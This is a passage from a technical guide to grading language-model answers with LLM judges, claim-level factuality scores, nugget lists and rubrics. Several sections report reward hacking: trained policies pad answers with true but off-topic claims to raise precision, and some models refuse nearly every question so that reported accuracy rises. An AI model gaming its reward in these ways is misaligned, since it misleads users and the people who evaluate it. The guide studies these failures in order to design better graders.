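The 0–5 scale is a sensible default, but the evidence for it is modest. It leads 0–100 by only 0.013 overall, each benchmark contributed just 25 items, and 0–10 did best on MT-Bench, probably the closest of the six benchmarks to scoring free-text answers. On every scale, agreement on open-ended text (the bottom three rows) is much weaker than the overall figure suggests. Raters could also give fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of the numbers and not how many options a judge should have.

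Changing the scale partway through a project is risky because an 8 out of 10 is not a reliable substitute for a 4 out of 5. Li and colleagues had the same judges score MT-Bench answers on all three scales, then rescaled the results to a common range. The average ICC between scales was only 0.74.

If pass or fail is enough, it's better to ask the model for only those two labels. In Deng and colleagues' science-question experiment, accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. Some decline is inevitable because five labels leave more ways to be wrong, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

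### Reading the score

A judge's printed score hides much of the information that the model computed. Before it writes a digit, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Normally the software either takes the most probable digit or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The alternative is to calculate the expected score:

expected score = sum of (score × its probability)

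Suppose a judge assigns one answer a probability of 0.1 for a score of 3, 0.3 for a 4 and 0.6 for a 5. It prints the most probable digit, 5, but the expected score is 0.3 + 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.5. A second answer with probabilities of 0.1 for a 4 and 0.9 for a 5 also gets a printed 5, but its expected score is 4.9. The expected score therefore shows that the judge rates the second answer slightly higher, even though both get the same printed digit.

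Judges often give two answers the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve judges on pairs of answers and found that scores bunched near the top of the scale. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs. Random sampling also makes scores vary. Over ten runs of each judgment, even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time.

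*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score with the most probable one across four judges, and the expected score did better in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers separately on a 1–9 scale, using the expected score raised accuracy at identifying the better answer from 84.0% to 88.0%, with ties counted as half right. The printed scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected score picked the better answer 72% of the time, compared with the 50% credit for a tie. Breaking ties therefore accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 points gained (0.17 × 22).

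A longer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. When the same researchers replaced the 1–9 scale with 1–99, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more often than before.

The probabilities of the permitted digits may not add up to 1, because the model gives some probability to other tokens, so they need rescaling before use. Some models write 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, so on a ten-point scale the probability of a 1 also includes the probability of a 10. A 0–5 scale avoids this problem.

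If a vendor doesn't provide token probabilities, a developer can run the judge several times with random sampling and average the scores. In the first example above, the average of ten runs would typically be within about 0.2 of 4.5. But Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made judges' scores stable but not accurate, because each judge's bias remained.

### Whether to show a reference answer

A reference answer makes the biggest difference when the judge doesn't know the answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with model solutions. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected expert verdicts on 1,200 answers from six models. They then asked LLM judges to mark the answers as correct or incorrect. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect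 agreement:

| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o judged answers without seeing an expert's answer, it did little better than chance on the questions it had itself answered wrong. Those are often the questions a developer most needs to grade, since they are likely to be hard. Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than this if it was given an expert's answer.

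Judges newer and stronger than GPT-4o are also less reliable without the correct answer in the prompt. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell research. Its kappa was 0.982 with the correct answer in the prompt and 0.557 without it. The answers were unusually hard to check because many of the questions required statistics from a database of 45,441 experimental records.

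Judges without a reference answer are often too generous. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this in three languages. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and human labels on a subset generally supported the changes. Han and colleagues found the same in two small Qwen judges, which passed 46% and 58% of wrong answers. Both ranked a system with no access to the research literature first out of six, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. Claude Opus 5.5 was too strict overall, passing 11% of wrong answers but failing 31% of correct ones. It was too generous mainly with answers built from database queries, passing 47% of the wrong ones.

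A reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues measured an average kappa across judges of 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had checked, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with subtly wrong references. Such errors are easy to miss, and 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. Checking one reference per question is usually enough, since going from one reference to five raised accuracy by only about one percentage point in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026).

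Giving a judge a reference answer can make its judgments worse when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Giving the judge the original article made its error reports more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and a judge may mistake those facts for errors.

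A judge needs the source passages to score faithfulness. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its passages did not give enough information. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the prompt also included the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100–$300 per square foot. On a larger benchmark, the cheapest of three judges did much better with the source than the most expensive did without it. Including only the most relevant 11% of the source worked nearly as well as including all of it.

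Retrieved passages help a judge only if they contain the evidence needed to check the answer. In the solar-cell experiment, eight passages raised Claude Opus 5.5's kappa only from 0.557 to 0.576, because eight were too few to confirm a median over hundreds of devices.

### Whether the judge should reason first

A judge that explains its score should write the explanation first. A language model generates text in order, so an explanation that follows the score can't affect it.

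Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before scoring doesn't always help. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, judges that skipped the explanation did better in 30 of 40 cases when scoring with expected values. After writing an explanation, a judge tends to put most of its probability on one score, so the probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty between, for example, a 4 and a 5. GPT-4o's accuracy was 88.0% without reasoning and 87.4% with it, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 79.3% without and 72.7% with. Explanations were more useful when small models had to name the better of two answers.

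Other experiments favour reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made weaker judges much less consistent, while the strongest stayed about as consistent or became more so. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with their built-in "thinking" switched on and off, and found that thinking raised the average score on a multilingual benchmark from 75.6 to 84.5.

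These results conflict less than they seem to. For the judges that did better without reasoning, the reasoning was a brief explanation written on request, whereas thinking models are trained to reason at length. The task probably matters too, since checking six statements against a passage takes several steps and spotting an irrelevant sentence takes hardly any. A good reference can also leave the judge little to work out. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, judges with a reference agreed with people better when they gave a verdict directly than when they reasoned first.

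A reasonable starting point is to have the judge score relevance directly, but reason about factuality and completeness before scoring them. Averaging the scores over several runs of this reasoning recovers some of the uncertainty that is lost with a single run.

### A prompt for each axis

The following prompts put these choices together. Words in braces stand for text that the developer's program inserts.

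**Relevance**

> Score how much of the answer helps to answer the question. Treat repetition and unnecessary background as irrelevant. Ignore whether statements are true and whether anything is missing.
>
> 5 = all of it helps; 3 = about half; 0 = none. Use 1, 2 and 4 for cases in between.
>
> Question: {question}
> Answer: {answer}
>
> Reply with one digit.

**Factuality**

> Check every statement in the answer against the numbered passages. Use no other knowledge. List each statement that the passages contradict or do not support, and cite the closest passage sentence by number. Ignore irrelevant or missing information.
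>
> 5 = no errors; 3 = errors only in side details; 0 = an error in what the question asks for. Use 1, 2 and 4 for cases in between.
>
> Passages: {numbered sentences}
> Question: {question}
> Answer: {answer}
>
> End with one digit on its own line.

**Completeness**

> List the facts that the question asks for, using the reference answer as a guide. Mark each one as addressed or missing. A wrong value counts as addressed, because another grader checks accuracy. Extra information does not change the score.
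>
> 5 = all addressed; 3 = about half; 0 = none. Use 1, 2 and 4 for cases in between.
>
> Question: {question}
> Reference answer: {reference}
> Answer: {answer}
>
> End with one digit on its own line.

The factuality prompt requires sentence numbers because Kumar and colleagues found that requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms by about 14%. If there are no passages but the question has one right answer, the prompt can use a verified reference instead. It should then include an instruction to treat the reference as correct, since Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule references they believed were wrong.

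A few answers with known faults make a quick test of any new prompt. For the Eiffel Tower question, assuming that the passages support everything except the date 1899, the scores should be close to these:

| Answer | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Padded | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Partial | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in a certain year and has a certain height." | 0 | 5 | 0 |

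The last answer shows why factuality should never be the only score, since an answer that makes no claims contains no errors. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, uses a similar check. For every case, its judges also score the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case. If the answer that only repeats the facts gets a respectable completeness score, the prompt is leading the judges to reward padding.

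### When to train a reward model instead

A prompted judge is usually the better choice at the start of a project, when labels are scarce and the criteria are still changing. It can also use a reference answer, which most reward models can't take as input. When Krumdick and colleagues asked graders to pick the correct answer from a pair, every LLM judge given an expert's reference beat all five leading reward models they tested.

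A trained model becomes attractive when the criteria are settled and there are many answers to score. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which are trained to return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. Unlike ordinary reward models, these accept new criteria in the request. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but were significantly more accurate than either decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

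The difference in cost matters mainly at high volume. One decision model made all 5,003 judgments in the study for about 6 cents, while the most expensive LLM judge cost about $20. Saving $20 would rarely justify training a model. But reinforcement learning might need scores for a million answers on three axes, which at the same rates would cost about $38 with the decision model and $12,300 with the LLM judge.

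Scores from judges that run on a vendor's servers can be hard to reproduce. Bavaresco (2025) points out that a vendor may retrain or retire a closed model at any time, which can make later comparisons invalid or impossible. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that upgraded between two years would have seen a large apparent drop in writing standards even if its students wrote equally well in both. Another judge became unavailable midway through the study.

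Developers can reduce this risk by requesting a specific model version and regularly rescoring a fixed set of answers. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest shift, of 19 points, required about 100. After changing judges, developers need to rescore old answers before comparing them with new ones. A team that has to reproduce its scores years later should use a model whose weights it can store, such as a reward model or an open-weight LLM judge.

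Teams can also use a prompted judge's scores as training labels for a cheaper reward model. This avoids most of the cost of human labelling, but the reward model will learn the judge's mistakes, so people still need to check a sample of the labels.

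## Checking factuality claim by claim

The factuality prompt in the previous section gives one digit for a whole answer, and a sentence-level reward model gives one verdict per sentence. Both are too coarse to separate true and false claims within a sentence. For example, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and now stands 330 metres tall" has the wrong date but the right height, and a sentence-level grader can only mark the whole sentence as wrong. A claim-level method checks the date and height separately and reports that half of the claims are supported.

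Most claim-level methods follow the same steps:

1. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of claims that make sense on their own. "It opened in 1889" becomes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889".
2. The model leaves out text that nobody could check, such as advice, opinions and fiction.
3. A search retrieves evidence for each claim, from a fixed collection of documents or from the web.
4. A language model compares each claim with its evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.
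5. A program turns the counts into a score.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) developed the method on biographies, which are full of checkable facts. The researchers asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based system PerplexityAI to write about 183 people. InstructGPT then split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. People corrected the splits and checked every fact against English Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so whole sentences would have been too coarse to label as supported or unsupported.

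A model's FActScore is the average share of its facts that the chosen source supports, ignoring any biography that the model declined to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, although PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Facts that annotators marked as irrelevant earned no credit but still counted towards the total. This lowered PerplexityAI's score the most, because it often copied search results about something else. Without the irrelevant facts in the total, it would have scored about 85%.

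Checking one biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. For each fact, it retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether they support the fact. The best variants came within 2 points of the human score, but the score is an average, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT was better at checking individual facts than a small LLaMA-based checker, yet it overestimated the score of biographies written by ChatGPT by almost 7 points, while the LLaMA-based checker was off by only 0.4. That small error was partly luck, since the LLaMA-based checker was off by 9.9 points on PerplexityAI's biographies.

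In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies with a method called SAFE, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A search query has to make sense on its own, so SAFE adds a step that replaces pronouns and other vague references. It also adds a measure of recall and a relevance check. To illustrate the check, Wei and colleagues use an answer about the Eiffel Tower that also mentions that the Nile is in Egypt.

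Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracted too much, including "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extractor also receives the question and the neighbouring sentences, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate step. Three people compared the two methods' claim lists for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments.

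VeriScore has no relevance check. Song and colleagues had tested SAFE's check on five texts, where it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of those removed were relevant. They also never saw a model bring up anything as irrelevant as the Nile. But the models they tested had not been trained to raise a claim-level score.

VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if search results either contradict it or fail to settle it, so an unsupported claim may still be true. Most unsupported claims are unsettled. When Song and colleagues' annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found support for 176, contradictions for 9, and nothing decisive for the other 135. One unsettled claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. It may well be true, but no search snippet mentioned both the tigers and the era.

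Scores also depend on how the extractor splits the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that the same answer can get a different FActScore under a different splitting method, and that a splitter may add information or lose a false claim. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), one method still produced claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", which are nearly always true and so raise the score.

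### Precision, recall and F1@K

Suppose an answer contains T claims, of which S have support. The basic score is precision:

P = S / T

Precision alone favours saying very little, since one safe claim earns a perfect score. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also estimate recall, using a number K of supported claims that they expect from a good answer:

R_K = min(1, S / K)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

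F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

If no claim has support, the score is 0. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.8. If K is 20, its recall is 0.4 and its F1@K is 0.64/1.2, or about 0.53.

This recall measures how many true claims an answer makes, not whether the answer is complete. K is the same for every question in a dataset, whether answering it takes two facts or fifty. With K at 20, the good Eiffel Tower answer, which has two true claims and omits nothing, gets a recall of 0.1 and an F1@K of 0.18. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours longer answers. In their tests, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.0 and a later one averaged 43.5. They attribute the drop to shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16.

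Researchers also choose K differently. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models made in each domain, which ranged from 11 to 32. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower and therefore easier to reach. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rejects K as "semi-arbitrary" and reports S directly. (It also objects that recall can exceed 1, but the formula above caps it.)

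### True claims that do not answer the question

None of these formulas measures whether claims are relevant to the question. If the answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gains ten true but off-topic claims, S becomes 18 and T becomes 20. Precision and recall both rise to 0.9, and F1@K rises from 0.53 to 0.9, even though the answer still contains the two unsupported claims and tells the reader nothing more about the subject.

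Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden can also earn perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Models they trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily exceeded 80% precision. Their remedy keeps only claims that don't imply one another and gives more weight to surprising ones. A claim's weight is −log of its probability given truisms such as "this person exists", so an obvious claim has a weight near zero. This handles obvious or repetitive padding, but an off-topic claim, such as a specific fact about the Nile, can be neither, so it needs a separate relevance test.

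This weakness matters more when the score is a training reward. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, described earlier, combines S / (1 + T) with terms for detail and for an LLM judge's approval. Adding ten true but off-topic claims raises the first term from 8/11 (0.73) to 18/21 (0.86).

Adding a claim raises the expected value of this term whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than the term's current value. If the current value is 0.73, adding a generality about iron towers with a 95% chance of support raises the expected value, while adding a relevant detail about the Eiffel Tower with a 60% chance lowers it. The term therefore rewards a policy for writing about whatever is easiest to get right, which often isn't what the user asked about.

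The researchers knew about this problem and designed the judge's term to prevent it. In an early experiment, they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To test the judge's term, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of the reward's three terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the model's answers before this training.

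| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. When the researchers read its answers, they found that general statements barely relevant to the question had inflated both precision and detail. Adding the judge to the precision reward lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points, so they chose that version as their main model.

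This is good evidence that the judge helps, but padding an answer can still raise its reward. The judge's term is worth at most 0.1. For the answer with 8 supported claims out of 10, adding seven true but off-topic claims raises the first term by 0.106, which more than offsets losing the judge's term entirely. The judge's term probably works as well as it does because the training algorithm compares four answers to the same question. If they have similar precision, 0.1 is enough to decide which one the algorithm reinforces.

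A win rate above 50% also doesn't show that the answers are free of filler, because the untrained model's answers contain filler too. GPT-4o played no part in the training, which makes the result more credible, but no human checked the answers, which the researchers attribute to cost. They also acknowledge that the model may have adapted to the quirks of VeriScore.

### Taking off-topic claims out of the score

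If a relevance filter removes off-topic claims from both S and T, the padded answer goes back to 8 out of 10 and an F1@K of 0.53, so filler doesn't change the score. If the filter removes them only from S, the answer has 8 creditable claims out of 20. Precision, recall and F1@K are then all 0.4, so filler lowers the score.

Amatya and colleagues added a filter to VeriScore, and their results are consistent with the filtered claims being removed from the supported count but kept in the total. On a set of general questions, the filter reduced the untrained model's supported claims from 19.9 to 15.9 per answer and its precision from 0.618 to 0.491, a drop of about a fifth in each. Removing the claims from both counts would have lowered precision less than half as much.

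The drop of 4 to 15 points in the precision of long answers, reported in an earlier section, therefore measures how much true but off-topic material the answers contained. It does not mean that the on-topic claims were less accurate than they had seemed. Min and colleagues' human annotators followed the same convention when they left irrelevant facts in the total.

Relevance is hard to judge. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand and agreed on the relevance of 84% of them, a kappa of 0.54. On the claims where they agreed, the filter was right about 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. In a small test by Song and colleagues, SAFE's relevance check also removed claims they considered relevant. One gave the construction dates of a castle, in an answer to a question about how castles looked inside. Song and colleagues call its removal a mistake because the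 castle was an example of a beautiful one, but a strict reader might also have removed it. If a filter leaves rejected claims in T, every such mistake penalises an answer for a useful detail.

Giving credit only to text that is both correct and needed has also worked as a training reward. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines precision this way and uses a list of points that each answer should cover to decide what is needed. On medical questions, the policy trained with this reward had a win rate of 68.0% against the untrained model, compared with 10.6% for a policy rewarded only for covering the points.

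### Five training methods on one model

Before comparing the five training methods on one Llama model, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce each method in its original setting, and none fully matched its published results. In the comparison on the Llama model, none of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. The scores below are for about 490 biographies, with K set to 20. FactGRPO is their name for the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

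| Method | What it favours in training | Claims per answer | Precision | Filtered precision | Filtered F1@20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | Answers with higher claim precision | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | Answers with above-average F1@100, and supported sentences | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, or declining to answer | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
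| FactGRPO | Precision and the judge's approval | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, and refusals when the model lacks the knowledge | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3. On the general questions, most of its answers contained no claims, and Amatya and colleagues gave those a precision of zero. Its average was therefore 0.101, but it would have been 0.781 without those answers.

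The only other statistically significant gain, FactGRPO's 0.017 increase in filtered F1@20, depends on the choice of K. The researchers used the median number of claims from an earlier batch of models to set K at 20. Including the final FactGRPO model would have raised K to 23, and at that value the gain is no longer significant.

On short factual questions, no method significantly beat the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH. The drop came mainly from the fine-tuning on example answers that both methods begin with, not from the rewards. After that stage, accuracy was already down to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH.

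A published accuracy score can also rise while the model gives fewer correct answers. KnowRL's developers reported that training raised their model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions and saw a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But this measure counts only the questions the model answered. After training, the refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

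KnowRL's reward encourages the model to decline to answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average. Declining is therefore better whenever p is below two thirds, as it nearly always is on SimpleQA.

The comparison is less informative about FactGRPO's reward. Filler can earn a high reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model that Amatya and colleagues had trained without the judge's term wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 on the first term. But the average reward rose by only 0.014 over that run's 400 training steps, so the policy had hardly learned to exploit anything. The original researchers' ablation, with full-length training, is better evidence that policies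 exploit this weakness.

The short run also makes it harder to judge the published gains from this comparison. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, while Amatya and colleagues' run raised it from 35.8% to 36.9% with about a tenth of the training. They also trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, instead of the whole model, and trained each method once. All the common tests used one small model and four English datasets, so results might differ with a larger model.

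### How much the measurement moves the score

Several measurement choices changed the scores more than any of the training methods improved them. Even when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of the answers.

Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on biographies from 0.442 to 0.331, even though the answers were the same. The K of 5 came from the median over twelve models, including several versions of FAITH, which gives very short answers. The K of 29 came from a single model scored alone. F1@K therefore depends partly on which other models are in the comparison.

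Changing the evidence had an even larger effect. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. The untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140, so the articles supported only about two fifths as many of its claims as the web results had. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from just below the untrained model in the ranking to above it.

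Part of the drop must come from true details that Wikipedia leaves out. Another part may come from filler, since a Wikipedia article about a person is unlikely to support general statements about garden design. Checking against a single article may therefore act as a crude relevance filter. Web search does not provide this filter, so a developer who switches between the two methods may change how much filler is penalized as well as how much evidence is available.

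Finally, Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts with human ones. Two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims, using the same kind of search results as VeriScore. They agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim 78% of the time (kappa 0.50), and VeriScore matched their shared verdict 84% of the time (kappa 0.65). The second figure covers only the claims on which both people agreed, which were probably the easier ones, so it doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person. Both annotators also thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

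VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it tends to underestimate precision. At those rates, a reported precision of 35% would mean a true precision of about 57%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the rates exclude claims on which the two people disagreed. Even so, a reward based on these verdicts would often penalise a policy for claims that the evidence supports.

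## Scoring completeness with lists of required points and rubrics

Someone has to decide what a complete answer contains before a grader can score completeness. Checking the claims in an answer can reveal which are false, but not what the answer leaves out. The question seldom lists the required points either. For example, a good answer to "How do I put out an oil fire in a pan?" says to turn off the heat, although the question doesn't mention heat.

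Wu and colleagues' completeness model, described earlier, learned to score completeness from pairs of answers, so it outputs a number without showing what is missing. The alternative is to write down the requirements for a complete answer, either as a list of facts or as a rubric of weighted criteria.

### Lists of nuggets

Fact lists go back to 2003 and the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. An assessor lists the short facts, called nuggets, that belong in a good answer. Each nugget is either "vital", meaning that a good answer must contain it, or "okay", meaning worthwhile but optional. The assessor then reads each answer and records which nuggets it contains, in whatever wording. The main score in recent years has been

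vital score = vital nuggets fully present / all vital nuggets

For the oil fire, "cover the pan with a lid" and "turn off the heat" might be vital points, and "leave the lid on until the pan is cool" might be an okay point. An answer that includes all of these except "turn off the heat" gets a vital score of 0.5 because it has one of the two vital points.

In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated both steps for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a document collection and write answers from what they find. GPT-4o read the relevant passages and built up a list of at most 30 nuggets, each no longer than 12 words. It labelled them vital or okay, and the software kept the top 20. In a second prompt, GPT-4o received an answer with up to ten nuggets at a time and marked each one as supported, partially supported or not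 supported. Partial support earns no credit in the vital score.

Writing a list by hand took NIST's assessors about two and a half hours per question, and editing a machine-written draft took about an hour. The assessors finished 56 questions, while the automatic version covered all 301.

The researchers compared the resulting rankings of 45 systems using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.887 between the fully automatic scores and human matching with human-edited nugget lists, so about 94% of pairs came out in the same order. It was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs, when the comparison used lists written entirely by hand. Some of that drop comes from having only 20 questions instead of 36, since a 20-question subset of the edited lists gave 0.826. The rest may be because people who edit a draft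 tend to stay close to it, which makes the edited lists resemble the automatic ones.

Agreement on individual questions was much weaker, with tau averaging only 0.49 even against the edited lists. When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o did only the matching, tau rose to 0.66. Automatic nuggets can therefore rank systems over a few dozen questions, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular answer is complete. If human time is short, it is better spent on the lists than on matching, because a list can be reused for every later answer, while matching has to be redone for each new system.

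The scores are less stable than the rankings. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. On the same edited nuggets, it found full support in 27% of cases and they found it in 36%, mostly because GPT-4o used "partially supported" more often. In 2025, the automatic grader was more generous than people. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues' *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports scores for 20 systems from both people and GPT-4.1 on the same nuggets. The vital scores average 0.25 from people and 0.34 from GPT-4.1, and every system scored higher with GPT-4.1. A vital score therefore means little unless you know which model did the matching.

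The 2025 questions were also longer, so the organisers split each one into simpler sub-questions and reported how many of these an answer covered. One fully supported nugget is enough to cover a sub-question, which makes the measure lenient. The best system by human scoring covered 70% of sub-questions but included only 39% of the vital nuggets.

### Nuggets as a training reward

A nugget list can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this with a method called RioRAG. For each training question, it retrieves web pages, extracts nuggets from each page separately, and merges them into one checklist without duplicates. The basic reward s is the share of the checklist that the answer covers. If the answer's length l exceeds a limit l₀, the reward shrinks:

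reward = s × exp(−k × ((l − l₀) / τ)^m)

The constants k, τ and m set how quickly the score shrinks once an answer exceeds the word limit. Suppose that k and m are 1, the limit is 400 words and τ is 200. An answer that covers 80% of the checklist in 600 words scores 0.8 × e^(−1), or about 0.29, while one that covers half of it in 400 words scores 0.5.

The researchers trained versions with parts of the method changed and tested them on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Higher is better in both columns:

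| Reward used in training | Fact recall | Information density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full RioRAG | 72.8% | 138.8 |
| No length penalty | 56.2% | 91.3 |
| Score from a 32-billion-parameter generative reward model | 54.7% | 97.2 |
| Checklist made from whole pages, without extracting nuggets first | 37.0% | 77.3 |

Removing the length penalty lowered recall, which is surprising because longer answers have more room for facts. During that run, answers grew very long while the reward barely changed. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but a flat reward fits the simpler explanation that nothing limited their length.

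The checklist is an imperfect definition of completeness because it doesn't label points as vital or okay, so a side detail from one web page counts as much as the main point. False statements lower the score only by making the answer longer, so the reward also needs a factuality grader.

### Rubrics and their arithmetic

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight, that an answer either meets or doesn't. Unlike a nugget list, it can include faults, which carry negative weights. Here is one for the oil fire:

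| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Says to cover the pan with a lid | 5 |
| Says to turn off the heat | 3 |
| Says to leave the lid on until the pan is cool | 2 |
| Says to pour water on the fire | −4 |

One way to score an answer is to add the positive weights it earned to the sizes of the negative weights it avoided, then divide by the sum of all the weights with their signs ignored:

score = (positive weights earned + negative weights avoided) / sum of absolute weights

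The weights here sum to 14. An answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the fault scores (5 + 3 + 4) / 14 = 0.86. If it meets the same two criteria but commits the fault by recommending water, it scores (5 + 3) / 14 = 0.57.

Another common formula adds the weights of all the criteria that apply, counting faults as negative, and divides by the total of the positive weights. The same two answers then score 8/10 = 0.8 and (8 − 4)/10 = 0.4. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this version as a training reward. Both formulas rank the answers to any one question in the same order, because one is a rescaled form of the other. But an empty answer, which contains no faults, scores 4/14 = 0.29 with the first formula and 0 with the second. The first formula therefore inflates averages, especially on questions whose rubrics list many faults.

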